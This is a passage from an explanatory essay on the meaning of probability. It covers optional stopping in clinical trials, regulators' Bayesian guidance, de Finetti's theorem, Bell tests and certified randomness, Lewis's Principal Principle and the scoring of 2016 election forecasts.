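The Bayesian solution needs a prior, which can be an advantage. If the engineer knows that the manufacturer never puts in enough chemical for more than 11.5 units of time, she can rule out longer times in her prior, and her interval becomes 10.73 to 11.5.

### Sampling until the result looks good

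The frequentist case is strongest when the person running the trial wants a particular answer. Neyman thought of a test as a rule of behaviour. If a regulator approves only drugs whose one planned trial has a p-value below 0.025, it will approve at most 2.5 per cent of the useless drugs that companies test. This holds whatever anyone believes about the drugs, so the regulator and the companies don't need to agree on a prior.

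The guarantee fails if companies may stop whenever they like. In 1969 Peter Armitage, the medical statistician whom Jaynes was criticising, and two colleagues calculated how often a useless treatment produces a significant result if a researcher repeats an ordinary 5 per cent test as the data come in. The rate is 14 per cent with five evenly spaced tests, 25 per cent with 20 and 53 per cent with 1,000. A researcher who never stops testing is certain to get a significant result, because the observed cure rate will eventually differ from the true one by more than any fixed number of standard errors. Even if the treatment cures exactly 60 per cent of patients, Omar can be sure of reaching a result that looks definitely higher.

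Nor is Omar's plan really a private thought. In a modern trial the researchers write it into the protocol before they treat anyone.

Bayesian methods don't automatically avoid the problem. After 70 cures in 100 patients, a flat prior gives a probability of 0.979 that the cure rate is above 60 per cent. This probability is close to one minus 0.025, Nora's p-value for the hypothesis that the rate is exactly 60 per cent. A Bayesian with a flat prior who stops as soon as this probability passes 0.975 will therefore announce false successes about as often as someone who keeps repeating the ordinary test.

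### A limit on misleading evidence

Jaynes answered with Savage's argument that a zealot can't reach an "appreciably false" conclusion, however long he keeps sampling. Data like Omar's suggest a cure rate of 70 per cent, give or take 5 percentage points. If the true rate were only 50 per cent, Jaynes wrote, the probability of *ever* getting such data would be extremely small.

We can check this by comparing two hypotheses, a rate of 70 per cent and a rate of 50 per cent. Each cure multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of 70 per cent by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each failure multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the true rate is 50 per cent, the two multipliers are equally probable and average 1. The ratio then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. She can't have more than one chance in 20 of ever reaching $20, since otherwise she could stop there and come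 out ahead on average. Likewise, the probability that the ratio ever reaches any number K is at most 1/K.

Omar's data are about 3,700 times as probable if the cure rate is 70 per cent as they are if it is 50 per cent. Picking 70 per cent after seeing the results is a little unfair, so we can instead spread the weight evenly over all cure rates and compare that mixture with 50 per cent. The ratio of the two probabilities, called a *Bayes factor*, is then 427. If the true rate is 50 per cent, the probability that Omar would ever get a Bayes factor this large is at most 1 in 427, however many patients he treated.

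But Omar wanted to beat 60 per cent, and his data are weak evidence that he did. The Bayes factor for "somewhere between 60 and 100 per cent, all equally probable" over "exactly 60 per cent" is only 2.4, so by the bound, a treatment that cures 60 per cent could produce evidence this strong up to 41 per cent of the time. Someone who began with even odds between these two hypotheses would end up 71 per cent sure that the treatment beat 60 per cent. The flat prior gave 97.9 per cent because it assigned no probability to a rate of exactly 60. The 71 per cent is the better guide if the new drug might be the same as the old one.

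Defenders of Savage can add that a very long trial would do little harm here. With tens of thousands of patients, Omar might find a cure rate of 60.6 per cent, with a margin of error small enough to wrongly exclude 60, but the difference would hardly matter to patients.

The bound also doesn't determine how many announced successes are false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 treatments, half of which cure 70 per cent of patients and half 50 per cent. Each researcher starts with even odds and stops when the likelihood ratio favours 70 per cent by 19 to 1, which makes the posterior probability 95 per cent. All 500 good treatments eventually reach that ratio, along with at most 26 bad ones, so at least 95 per cent of the announcements are correct even though the researchers stopped as soon as the results were favourable. But if only 10 of the 1,000 treatments are good and the researchers still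 start with even odds, 10 correct announcements could come with as many as 52 false ones. Neyman's kind of error rate, the share of bad treatments that are announced as successes, is at most 1 in 19 in both cases, but the accuracy of the Bayesian's 95 per cent depends on the prior.

### Methods that allow early stopping

Frequentist methods for stopping a trial early require a plan, which Omar didn't have. Since the 1970s, medical statisticians have commonly planned a few interim analyses and required stronger evidence at each than a single test would need, so that the total chance of a false success stays at the usual level.

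Newer methods don't need a stopping rule fixed in advance. Glenn Shafer, who rejected single-number probabilities in the dispute over Cox's theorem, argued in 2021 that we should present a statistical test as a bet. Someone bets against a hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. If she turns $1 into $20, she can reject the hypothesis with at most a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a true one, whenever she chooses to stop. Her winnings are an *e-value*, and a Bayes factor against a single exact cure rate is one kind of e-value. The guarantee is the gambler's bound again, which Bayesians and frequentists both accept.

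We can use this to give Omar a valid interval, made up of every cure rate against which the Bayes factor for the evenly weighted mixture is below 20. For 70 cures in 100 patients, it runs from 54 to 83 per cent, compared with 61 to 79 for Nora's ordinary interval. Omar's interval is wider because it must stay valid whenever he stops, and it includes the 60 per cent that he hoped to exclude.

Jaynes would still have objected to the wider interval, because the patients' results are the same in both hospitals. A Bayesian interval describes what we know about the treatment after these hundred patients, which is what a doctor choosing a treatment needs. Omar's wider interval protects people who must deal with many researchers like him. A regulator also has to worry about the incentives it gives companies, and Neyman's guarantee is useful for that.

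### What the cure rate is

Someone who believes in physical chance can easily explain θ as the unknown chance of a cure, which is the same for every patient and which the trial estimates. Jaynes and de Finetti couldn't explain θ this way, yet both gave it a probability distribution. If probabilities only described what people know, a probability of an unknown probability would make little sense.

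De Finetti's answer was his theorem about exchangeable events, known as the representation theorem. If a doctor regards the patients as exchangeable, however many there are, her probability for any particular sequence of r cures and n − r failures must have the form

P(sequence) = ∫ θ^r (1 − θ)^(n−r) f(θ) dθ, with θ running from 0 to 1.

So she reasons as if every patient had the same unknown chance θ of a cure, and f describes her uncertainty about θ. The theorem derives both θ and f from her opinions about patients. In *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction*, Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk (2007) stress that θ is only a parameter. The function f gives her probabilities for the share of patients who would recover in an endless series. Because that share is a frequency, f does not give probabilities of a probability.

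The shape of f depends on what she knows. Porta Mana and colleagues describe a trickster's coin that always lands heads or always lands tails, but we don't know which. Half of f is at θ = 0 and half at θ = 1. We give heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, and after seeing the result we are certain about every later toss.

They also think de Finetti's approach is incomplete, because it starts from a judgement that the events are exchangeable and leaves the reasons for that judgement outside the mathematics. Following Laplace and Jaynes, they propose listing the possible circumstances behind the results and giving each a probability. For the drug, these might be different strains of an infection, some of which it kills more reliably than others. Jaynes similarly treated θ as a convenient label for hypotheses. Listing circumstances this way seems closer to how doctors think, since they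 usually have reasons for treating patients as alike. It also helps them notice when they shouldn't. For example, if the nurses became better at giving the drug during the trial, the order of the patients matters and the theorem doesn't apply.

With a flat f, the formula gives a simple probability for the next patient. We divide the probability of 71 cures and 30 failures in a given order by that of 70 cures and 30 failures. Since the integral of θ^a × (1 − θ)^b is a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!, nearly everything cancels, and the answer is 71/102, or about 0.696. This is Laplace's *rule of succession*. After r successes in n trials, the probability of another is

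(r + 1)/(n + 2).

The rule gives the frequency we would get if we had seen two more patients, one of whom recovered. With no data it gives 1/2, and with a lot of data it comes very close to the observed frequency.

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Using 5,000 years of recorded history, he put the odds that the sun would rise again at 1,826,214 to 1. People have mocked this ever since, though he immediately added that anyone who understood what causes day and night would give far higher odds. The rule is for someone who knows only the count and that both results are possible, and who has no reason to favour one cure rate over another. Doctors usually know more than this about a drug by the time they test it on 100 people.

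The probability of 71/102, or 0.696, also isn't a property of the next patient. Suppose stored blood samples show that 60 of the 100 patients had a certain marker, and that 58 of those recovered, compared with 12 of the 40 without it. The rule gives a new patient with the marker a probability of 59/62, or 0.95, and one without it 13/42, or 0.31. Before the blood test, 0.696 was reasonable for either patient, just as Ana was right to give heads 1/2 without knowing which side of the coin had started up.

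### Medical regulators in 2025 and 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, published for comment in January 2026, combines the two approaches. Under the draft, a company can define success as a high enough posterior probability that the drug's effect exceeds some threshold. The required probability depends on how the company uses Bayesian methods.

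If a company uses Bayesian methods only to run a complicated trial with early stopping, or starts from a prior with little information, the draft suggests choosing the threshold so that useless drugs succeed no more than 2.5 per cent of the time. The company should also specify in advance what would count as success at each interim analysis. Omar would therefore have to declare his plan and meet a stricter threshold. The draft also says that a sceptical prior can serve the same purpose as a stricter threshold, because it offsets lucky early results.

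If the prior accurately summarises the evidence from before the trial, however, the draft allows people to interpret the posterior literally. A probability of 0.98 that the drug works means a probability of 0.02 that it doesn't, and the FDA can decide whether that is small enough. The draft also explains that the Bayesian false positive rate is the share of successful drugs that are useless, whereas frequentists measure how often useless drugs succeed. The 1 in 19 and the 52 false announcements above differ in the same way.

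The FDA had already accepted such evidence. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, which prevents repeated infections with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*, after a phase 3 trial. The trial's main analysis used a Bayesian model to include data from an earlier trial. For two diabetes drugs, supporting analyses of trials in children borrowed results from adults. The reviewers accepted this because the disease works similarly in both groups, even though it progresses differently. De Finetti left this kind of judgement outside the mathematics, and here experts had to give their reasons for it.

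The draft isn't binding. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the statistician Yuan Ji interprets it as much more than permission to use Bayesian methods, because companies must justify their priors and show in advance how their designs would perform. RAPS, a professional society for people in drug regulation, reported that industry groups supported the draft but wanted clarifications and more examples. Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026) still described it as a draft in June 2026.

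Europe is moving more slowly. At a workshop in June 2025, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) discussed error rates, the choice of priors and the limits of borrowing outside data, especially for small groups of patients. The same month, ICH, an international council of regulators and drug companies, endorsed the draft guideline *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), which covers trials that change as results come in. The EMA then invited comments on its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) until the end of April 2026. According to RAPS, the agency plans to publish a draft of the reflection paper in 2027 and the final version in 2028.

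## Quantum measurements on a pair of photons

In the cases so far, someone with more information could always have given a better probability. Dan measured the coin's launch, and the blood marker showed which patients would probably recover. Quantum physics provides the strongest objection to Jaynes's view because it deals with events for which nobody has ever found such additional information.

A photon, a particle of light, has a polarisation, which we can picture as a direction at right angles to its path. A polarising crystal sends each photon to one of two detectors, marked + and −. Suppose an experimenter prepares photons with vertical polarisation. If her crystal is upright, they all go to +. If she turns it by an angle α, each photon goes to + with probability cos²α, which is 85.4 per cent at 22.5° and 50 per cent at 45°. At 45°, one photon may go to + and the next, prepared in exactly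 the same way, to −. Quantum theory contains no other quantity she could have measured beforehand to tell them apart. The 50 per cent doesn't seem to depend on what anybody knows, and any laboratory can confirm it by counting. Many physicists would call it a physical chance.

### Causes nobody has found

Jaynes saw this as the mind projection fallacy, in which people mistake their ignorance of a cause for the absence of one. In *Physics of "Random Experiments"* he compared physicists with biologists. A biologist who finds that protein is never digested without pepsin infers that pepsin is one of the causes of digestion. If pepsin sometimes fails, she assumes a second factor is missing and looks for it. Jaynes said biologists had discovered most enzymes, vitamins and viruses this way.

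Jaynes's example from physics was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. No electrons come out in the dark, so light is a cause. But even under a perfectly steady laser, we can't predict from anything we know about the light when each electron will come out. A biologist would look for a second cause. Jaynes complained that physicists had concluded instead that light determines only a probability, and that they treated anyone who kept looking as incompetent.

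He was right that this is a bad inference. He also expected the search to succeed, because physicists were learning to control individual atoms. He predicted that within a century every schoolboy would know the true causes. Physicists now routinely trap and manipulate single atoms and have found no such causes, though most of his hundred years are still to come. The biologists' missing factor, however, was always something present in the tissue they were studying. In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test for local causes of this kind without knowing what they are.

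### Two photons and four settings

Some light sources emit photons in *entangled* pairs. One photon of each pair goes to Alice and the other to Bob, who are far apart and each have a crystal. Whatever angle they choose, each gets + half the time. But whenever they choose the same angle, they get the same result.

Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen had discussed a similar case in 1935. Once Alice has her result, she can predict with certainty what Bob will get at that angle. If nothing she does can affect his distant photon, they argued, the photon must have carried the answer all along. Quantum theory doesn't include such answers, so they concluded that it was incomplete. Potvin, in *Influence and Inference in Bell's Theorem*, compares this to a pair of gloves in two boxes. Someone who finds the left glove in one box knows at once that the other box holds the right one, however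 far away it is, and nobody finds this mysterious.

Bell asked what happens when the angles differ. According to quantum theory, the results match with probability cos²α, where α is the angle between the two crystals. *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof* (Gill, Helland and Jongejan, 2026) gives an example in which Alice chooses between 0° and 45°, and Bob between 22.5° and 67.5°.

| Alice | Bob | Angle between them | Probability that the results match |
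|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 22.5° | 22.5° | 0.854 |
| 45° | 22.5° | 22.5° | 0.854 |
| 45° | 67.5° | 22.5° | 0.854 |
| 0° | 67.5° | 67.5° | 0.146 |

Now suppose that the photons are like gloves, with a pre-set answer for every angle, and that Alice's choice of angle doesn't affect Bob's photon. To imitate quantum theory, the two photons' answers should match in the first three rows and differ in the last. But if Alice's answer at 0° equals Bob's at 22.5°, which equals Alice's at 45°, which equals Bob's at 67.5°, then the answers in the last row match as well. So each pair gets at most three of the four rows right. If Alice and Bob choose their angles by tossing coins, pairs with pre-set answers will succeed in about 75 per cent of trials at best, while quantum theory predicts 85.4 per cent.

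Physicists usually express the same limit with averages. Count + as 1 and − as −1, and let E be the average product of the two results at a given pair of angles. The *CHSH quantity*, named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, is

S = E(0°, 22.5°) − E(0°, 67.5°) + E(45°, 22.5°) + E(45°, 67.5°).

Let A and A′ be Alice's pre-set answers at 0° and 45°, and B and B′ Bob's at 22.5° and 67.5°. One pair then contributes

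A × (B − B′) + A′ × (B + B′).

Bob's two answers are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The total is always 2 or −2, so its average can't be more than 2. In quantum theory, the first, third and fourth averages are 0.707 and the second is −0.707, which makes S = 2√2, or about 2.83.

The limit on S is still 2 if each photon's result is determined at random when it reaches the detector. *Bell's theorem is an exercise in the statistical theory of causality* (Gill, 2022) explains that we can treat any random event at a detector as if it had happened in advance and add its result to the hidden information. Potvin works out an example with spinning particles, each of which has a definite hidden direction and responds to its detector with the correct quantum probability for a single particle. The correlation between the two sides is then only half as strong as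 quantum theory predicts, so S would be 1.41.

This is also awkward for people who believe in physical chance. Bell's target, as Norsen (2008) emphasises in *Local Causality and Completeness*, was the idea that causes act locally, though many physicists wrongly believe that his theorem conflicts only with determinism. If each photon had its own tendency to go to +, fixed by its past and by the crystal in front of it, S would not exceed 2. Any physical chance must therefore belong to the pair as a whole.

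### The experiments

Alain Aspect's group in Paris measured S at 2.697 in 1982, with an uncertainty of 0.015. But Alice's and Bob's stations were only about 12 metres apart and the crystals stayed at the same angles for long periods, so one side's setting could in principle have influenced the other side. The group then switched quickly between settings, but in a regular pattern, so the photons' behaviour could in principle still have depended on the upcoming settings.

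Detectors also missed most of the photons. *Statistics, Causality and Bell's Theorem* (Gill, 2012) describes how photons with results fixed in advance could then produce any correlation among the detected pairs. Each photon would leave the source with one angle already set, along with its result at that angle, and would go undetected if measured at a different one. A quarter of the pairs would be detected on both sides. In a 1998 experiment in Innsbruck that found S = 2.73, only about one in twenty detected photons had a detected partner on the other side.

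In 2015, three groups dealt with both problems at once. In Delft, physicists entangled electrons in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart and counted every trial in which a signal had confirmed the entanglement. They got S = 2.42 in 245 trials, with a p-value of 0.039 on the assumption that causes are local. Groups in Vienna and in Boulder, Colorado, used photons and a related inequality that tolerates more losses. Gill and colleagues report p-values of about 4 in 10³¹ for Vienna and 2 in 10 million for Boulder. The Vienna group allowed for the possibility that results depend on earlier trials, using the same kind of gambling argument that limited Omar's misleading evidence. The p-value of a Munich experiment published in 2017 should have been about 7 per cent, not 2.6 in a billion, so the result was less decisive than it first appeared. The measured values are smaller than 2.83 because real equipment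 is imperfect, but they agree with quantum theory's predictions for such equipment. Aspect, Clauser and Anton Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in physics for their earlier experiments.

The remaining assumption is that the choice of settings is independent of the photons. The Delft group says its layout ensured this, while the Munich and Boulder groups say no experiment can do so completely. *Superdeterminism* is the view that the settings and the measurement results share a cause in the distant past. It can't be refuted, but it would require a coin toss in Delft to be coordinated with an electron over a kilometre away, just strongly enough to reach the quantum value. Gill argues that accepting it would mean abandoning science, because we could dismiss any randomised experiment in the same way, including every clinical trial.

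### Jaynes's objection to Bell

Jaynes thought in 1989 that Bell had made two hidden assumptions. The first concerns the formula with which Bell expressed locality. Write λ for all the hidden information the photons carry, a and b for the two angles, and A and B for the two results. Bell's formula is

P(A and B | a, b, λ) = P(A | a, λ) × P(B | b, λ).

But the product rule says

P(A and B | a, b, λ) = P(A | B, a, b, λ) × P(B | a, b, λ).

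According to Jaynes, Bell left B and b out of Alice's probability because Bell thought a conditional probability must express a physical influence. But in the earlier urn example, we learn about the first ball from the second, even though the second draw can't influence the first. In Jaynes's view, Alice's measurement likewise changes what we know about Bob's photon but not the photon itself, so only a "logical inference" travels faster than light.

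Jaynes was right about how probabilities change. When we know only which angle Alice chose, the probability of either result for Bob stays at 50 per cent. We change it only when we learn her *result*, for example to 85.4 or 14.6 per cent. Nobody can use this to send a message.

It fails as an objection to Bell, though. Bell's formula is a physical hypothesis about λ, and Potvin says it "does not contradict" the general rule, any more than treating three well-shaken dice as independent does. With gloves, seeing the right glove in Bob's box changes our probability for Alice's box. But if λ includes which glove went into which box, we already know Alice's glove, and seeing Bob's doesn't change our probability. Under Bell's formula, photons are like this, and any correlation comes from something in their shared past. The urn is a bad comparison because the first draw physically changes what remains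 for the second. We can infer backwards from the second draw to the first, but that inference relies on this physical connection, and Alice and Bob have none unless something travels faster than light.

Jaynes's second complaint was that Bell had overlooked hidden variables that change with time. If λ oscillates so that measuring a photon gives + during half of each cycle, we would see + half the time. Two entangled photons could oscillate in step, and the exact time between the measurements would then determine whether the results match. Jaynes thought Einstein would have liked such a theory.

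At the conference where he presented these ideas, Jaynes heard about a theorem by the physicist Steve Gull, which says that two computers running independently can't reproduce the quantum results. He saw that this was a serious problem and asked for a year to look for a hidden assumption in the theorem.

Gill, in *Time, Finite Statistics, and Bell's Fifth Position*, turned the idea into a challenge. A sceptic programs three computers to act as a source and two measuring stations. In each of 15,000 trials, the source may send the stations any data. Gill then tosses a separate coin to choose each station's setting, and each station must output 1 or −1 without receiving the other's setting. Between trials the computers may exchange all their data and rewrite their programs. They may also have synchronised clocks, so the challenge allows Jaynes's oscillating variables. Whatever the programs do,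 the probability that their results come close to the quantum value is less than 1 in 10³². Gill said he would bet 3,000 euros against anyone who tried.

The only probabilities in this proof are those of the coin tosses, which even Jaynes accepted as one half. The rest is arithmetic on the four rows. Jaynes had demanded that a local theory predict frequencies in real experiments, and the proof sets a limit on those frequencies.

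Beck (2018), in *Contrasting Implications of the Frequentist and Bayesian Interpretations of Probability*, still defends Jaynes. He says that Bell's condition violates the product rule, and he constructs a hidden-variable model that gives the quantum probabilities, though he doesn't claim that it describes the actual physics. The model couldn't run on Gill's separated computers, since nothing that reproduces the quantum probabilities can. Beck also shows that the CHSH limit must hold if the four results have a joint probability distribution. Pre-set answers would have such a distribution, so his calculation rules them out whenever the limit is broken.

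Jaynes's theory of probability can also lead to Bell's conclusion. Schmelzer (2017), in *EPR-Bell realism as a part of logic*, derives Bell's inequality from Jaynes's rules and the assumption that no cause acts faster than light. He gives up that assumption and proposes that faster-than-light influences travel in a hidden universal time. He also thinks Jaynes's logic rules out superdeterminism, because it would be irrational to assume that coin tosses and photons are connected without information that suggests it.

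Russell O'Connor, an admirer of Jaynes, argues in *Clearing Up "Clearing Up Mysteries"* (2015) that Jaynes was right that Bell's theorem doesn't prove that anything acts at a distance, but wrong to hope that a classical theory with changing variables could explain the results. Both points seem correct. Jaynes's objection is still a reason not to treat a change in our probabilities as an event at Bob's end, but it doesn't support his expectation that physicists would find local causes.

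### What the probabilities could still be

Bell's theorem leaves several accounts of the photons standing, and they disagree about what the 0.854 describes.

**Bohmian mechanics**, which David Bohm developed in 1952 from Louis de Broglie's idea, is deterministic. Particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them. Their starting positions determine every result, as a coin's launch determines how it lands. Probability reflects ignorance of those positions, as Jaynes wanted. But the wave connects distant particles, so Alice's setting can affect Bob's particle immediately. Bohmians must also assume that the starting positions follow the pattern quantum theory requires, much as Strevens needed a smooth spread of launches. No one in a Bohmian world could play Dan's role, because the theory implies that nobody can know the positions precisely enough to beat the quantum probabilities.

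In the **many-worlds interpretation**, the quantum wave evolves deterministically, and after the measurement one version of Alice sees + and another sees −. The theory can be local because both results occur. But if matching and differing results both occur, it is hard to say what 0.854 means. Counting the two cases would suggest a probability of one half. O'Connor hopes that a symmetry argument like the one Jaynes used for Bertrand's chord could supply the right numbers. David Deutsch and David Wallace have tried to derive them from rules for rational choice, but critics think the rules already assume the conclusion.

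Others accept **physical chance**. Gill thinks that quantum randomness is irreducible and that we should stop assuming that unperformed measurements have results. Collapse theories add rare random jumps to the equations for the wave. Their predictions therefore differ slightly from those of standard quantum theory, and experimenters are testing them. Popper would have called these chances propensities, though they would have to belong to an arrangement that includes both stations.

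**QBism** (originally *quantum Bayesianism*), which Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack developed and David Mermin joined, is an approach that Jaynes didn't consider. For a QBist, Alice's 0.854 is her own degree of belief about what she will experience when she learns Bob's result. To de Finetti's requirement of consistency, QBists add the quantum rule for calculating probabilities, which connects her beliefs about different experiments. They reject hidden facts. Even when Alice is certain that Bob's result will match hers, QBists hold that her certainty is still only a belief and doesn't show that his photon carried the answer. They therefore reject the first step of Einstein's argument, and in their view nothing has to travel between the stations.

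QBism shows that someone can treat probability as belief without expecting to find a hidden cause. It is closer to de Finetti's view than to Jaynes's, because two QBists with the same information may disagree. Ballentine finds this kind of view unnatural. He asks what state of knowledge would lead somebody to the exact pattern of probabilities for the electron in a hydrogen atom, unless she already believed everything quantum theory says. A QBist can answer that physicists do believe it, for good reasons. But she still has to explain why the theory is so successful, and believers in physical chance have a shorter explanation.

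Ballentine also uses an example with two observers to argue that the quantum description can't be a state of knowledge. An experimenter prepares a vertically polarised photon. She tells one observer that it is either vertical or horizontal, and another that it may also be at 45° either way. Although they know different things, quantum theory gives them the same description of the photon, with a probability of one half for + at every angle. If a test for vertical polarisation then gives +, the first observer is certain that the photon was vertical, while the second gives this a probability of only one half. But Ana's coin was similar, since two different states of knowledge both gave heads one half on the first toss and differed only about later ones. Ballentine's example shows that one set of probabilities doesn't capture everything a person knows, which a Jaynesian can accept.

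| Account | Is there a hidden fact that decides Bob's result? | What 0.854 describes |
|---|---|---|
| Bohmian mechanics | Yes, but not a local one | Ignorance of the starting positions |
| Many worlds | No, because both results occur | Disputed |
| Physical chance | No | A tendency of the whole arrangement |
| QBism | No | One person's degree of belief |

Physicists haven't agreed on any of these. In July 2025, *Nature* published a survey of more than 1,100 researchers, which Elizabeth Gibney reported under the headline "Physicists disagree wildly on what quantum mechanics says about reality". The most popular answer, with 36 per cent, was the Copenhagen interpretation associated with Niels Bohr, which uses quantum theory to predict measurements but not to describe what happens between them. Views that treat quantum theory as being about information, including QBism, had 17 per cent, many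 worlds 15 and Bohmian mechanics 7. Only about a quarter of respondents thought their favourite interpretation was correct. Gill, Helland and Jongejan are also divided, defending three different interpretations although they agree about the mathematics and the experiments.

### Certified random numbers

Bell tests are also useful for producing random numbers for encryption and lotteries. Since a deterministic program can produce numbers that look random, no statistical test on a list of numbers can show that nobody knew them in advance. A high value of S in a Bell test can show this, under certain assumptions.

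If no signal can pass between the stations during a trial, an eavesdropper with any hidden information can guess Alice's next result with probability at most 3/2 − S/4. At S = 2 the limit is 1, because all the results could come from a list the eavesdropper already has. At S = 2.83 it is 0.79. If we also assume that the eavesdropper must obey quantum theory, the limit at S = 2.83 falls to 0.5. Software can then compress many partly unpredictable results into a shorter string that is almost perfectly unpredictable.

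Stefano Pironio and colleagues first did this in 2010 and got 42 random bits from about 3,000 trials with two trapped ions. In 2025, a group at the University of Colorado and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported on a public service that uses entangled photons. In its first 40 days, it produced 512 certified bits on 7,434 of 7,454 attempts.

The certificate requires some randomness to start with, so that the devices cannot predict the settings. No information may leak out of the stations, and users have to trust the ordinary computers that record and process the data. The certificate would be worthless if superdeterminism were true.

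The test also doesn't prove that the results had no cause. If Bohmian mechanics were true, hidden positions would decide every bit, but the certificate would still be valid because nobody could know those positions well enough to guess the bits. The test certifies a limit on what anyone outside the laboratory could have known. Jaynes's definition of probability is well suited to expressing this limit because it is a claim about states of knowledge.

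### Lewis and the radioactive atom

Suppose, however, that physical chances exist. The philosopher David Lewis asked in 1980 how they would be related to a person's degrees of belief. His answer, the *Principal Principle*, is that anyone who knows the chance of an event should believe in it to the same degree:

P(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x.

Here E is any other *admissible* evidence she has. Roughly, evidence is admissible if it gives her information about A only by giving her information about A's chance. Lewis thought that everything about the past was normally admissible.

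Technetium-99m, which hospitals use for scans, has a half-life of six hours, so a technician who knows this should give a probability of one half that a particular atom will decay in the next six hours. Learning that the atom has already survived for two days should not change that probability, because an atom's age doesn't affect its chance of decaying. A detector's record from the end of the six hours would be inadmissible evidence, because it would show whether the atom had decayed. If she somehow had that record, she should believe it instead of relying on the half-life.

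The principle also covers people who don't know the chance. Suppose the atom is, for all the technician knows, equally likely to be fluorine-18, which has a half-life of just under two hours and a chance of about 0.90 of decaying within six. Her probability of decay within six hours should then be 0.70, the average of 0.50 and 0.90. This number describes her knowledge of the chances, and neither kind of atom has a 0.70 chance of decaying in that time.

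Lewis didn't derive the principle from anything more basic. He thought it contained most of what we know about chance. Critics have asked why we should base our beliefs on a tendency that no one can observe directly. Jaynes could reach the same probability of one half without the principle. The technician knows that half of all such atoms decay within six hours and has no information that distinguishes her atom from the others, so she treats it like them.

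The two accounts differ about what more she could learn. Jaynes treats one half as provisional, because a future physicist might measure whatever makes this atom decay early. If the chance is real, no information about the past can improve on one half. Dan did improve on one half for the coin by measuring its launch, and Lewis held that in a deterministic world the only chances are 0 and 1. Nobody has ever done better than one half for the atom, and after the Bell experiments we have less reason to expect that anybody will.

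Even someone who firmly believes in chance also needs probabilities of Jaynes's kind. Once the six hours are over, whether the atom has decayed is already settled, like the identity of the face-down card, but a technician in the next room who hasn't seen the detector should still give a probability of one half.

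## A forecast for one election

The technician could rely on countless atoms exactly like hers, but each presidential election happens only once. Donald Trump beat Hillary Clinton in the election of 8 November 2016. That day, Nate Silver's website FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 28.6 per cent chance, as The Independent reported. Two days earlier, the neuroscientist Sam Wang's Princeton Election Consortium had given him between 1 and 2 per cent.

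The two sites agreed about who was ahead. According to Votamatic (2016), the political scientist Drew Linzer's forecasting site, the best guess of every model that relied on polls was a Clinton win with 323 of the 538 electoral votes. FiveThirtyEight's forecast was closer to even because Silver's model put less trust in the polls. Wang (2016), in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, explained how much this matters. He calculated that the polls would all have to move by 2.6 points to produce a tie. Then he had to choose a typical size for the error that the polls shared, which he called "an exercise in judgment, to put it mildly". For a lead of 2.6 points, his formula gives these probabilities:

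| Typical shared error in the polls | Clinton | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 98% | 2% |
| 1.1 points | 95% | 5% |
| 4 points | 72% | 28% |

On election morning, in *Final Projections 2016*, Wang used an error of 1.1 points and a slightly smaller lead, which gave Trump a 7 per cent chance of winning. That December, in the Princeton Election Consortium's *Two ways to estimate primary outcomes without polls*, he wrote that FiveThirtyEight had allowed for an error of about four points and that his own estimate had been too low. So nearly all the difference between 1 per cent and 29 per cent came from one judgement about how wrong polls can be.

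### What the number describes

FiveThirtyEight's model simulated the election thousands of times, and Trump won 28.6 per cent of the simulations. That frequency exists only inside a computer program, whose writers decided how far off the polls could be. Someone who wants a frequency in the world might imagine history repeating many times, with Trump winning 28.6 per cent of the reruns. The statistician Philip Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, finds this "closer to science fiction than to real science", because we can observe only one world. He accepts it as a way of picturing a probability, which doesn't require believing in the other worlds.

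A propensity theorist could say that the American electorate had a 28.6 per cent tendency to elect Trump. But once the last polling station had closed, no tendency was left, as with the face-down card, and a forecaster who had heard no results could still sensibly have given Trump a 28.6 per cent chance.

For Jaynes, the probability describes what someone can infer from the polls and the record of past polling errors. So it has no true value to match, but some forecasts can still be better than others.

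### Scoring a forecast

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known way to score a probability. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

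| Forecast for Trump | Brier, Trump wins | Brier, Clinton wins | Logarithmic, Trump wins | Logarithmic, Clinton wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight, 28.6% | 0.51 | 0.08 | 1.25 | 0.34 |
| Princeton, 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| Princeton on election morning, 7% | 0.86 | 0.005 | 2.66 | 0.07 |
| A coin toss, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

FiveThirtyEight did much better than Princeton on both scores. But somebody who knew nothing about politics and said 50 per cent would have beaten them both, so a score for one event is weak evidence of skill.

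These formulas reward honesty. Suppose that a forecaster believes Trump's chance is 0.29 and considers announcing some other number p. The Brier score she should expect is

0.29 × (1 − p)² + 0.71 × p² = (p − 0.29)² + 0.206.

This is smallest when p is 0.29, so she does best by reporting the probability she believes. The same is true of the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score she should then expect is the entropy of her forecast, the quantity Jaynes maximised for the die. Statisticians call such scoring rules *proper*.

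Simpler rules often lack this property. If we didn't square the difference, her expected score would be 0.29 + 0.42 × p, and she would do best by announcing that Trump had no chance. Counting correct calls is no better because, as BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* points out, it ignores the difference between probabilities of 51 per cent and 99 per cent. Wang called 46 states correctly and Silver 45, so Wang did better on that measure.

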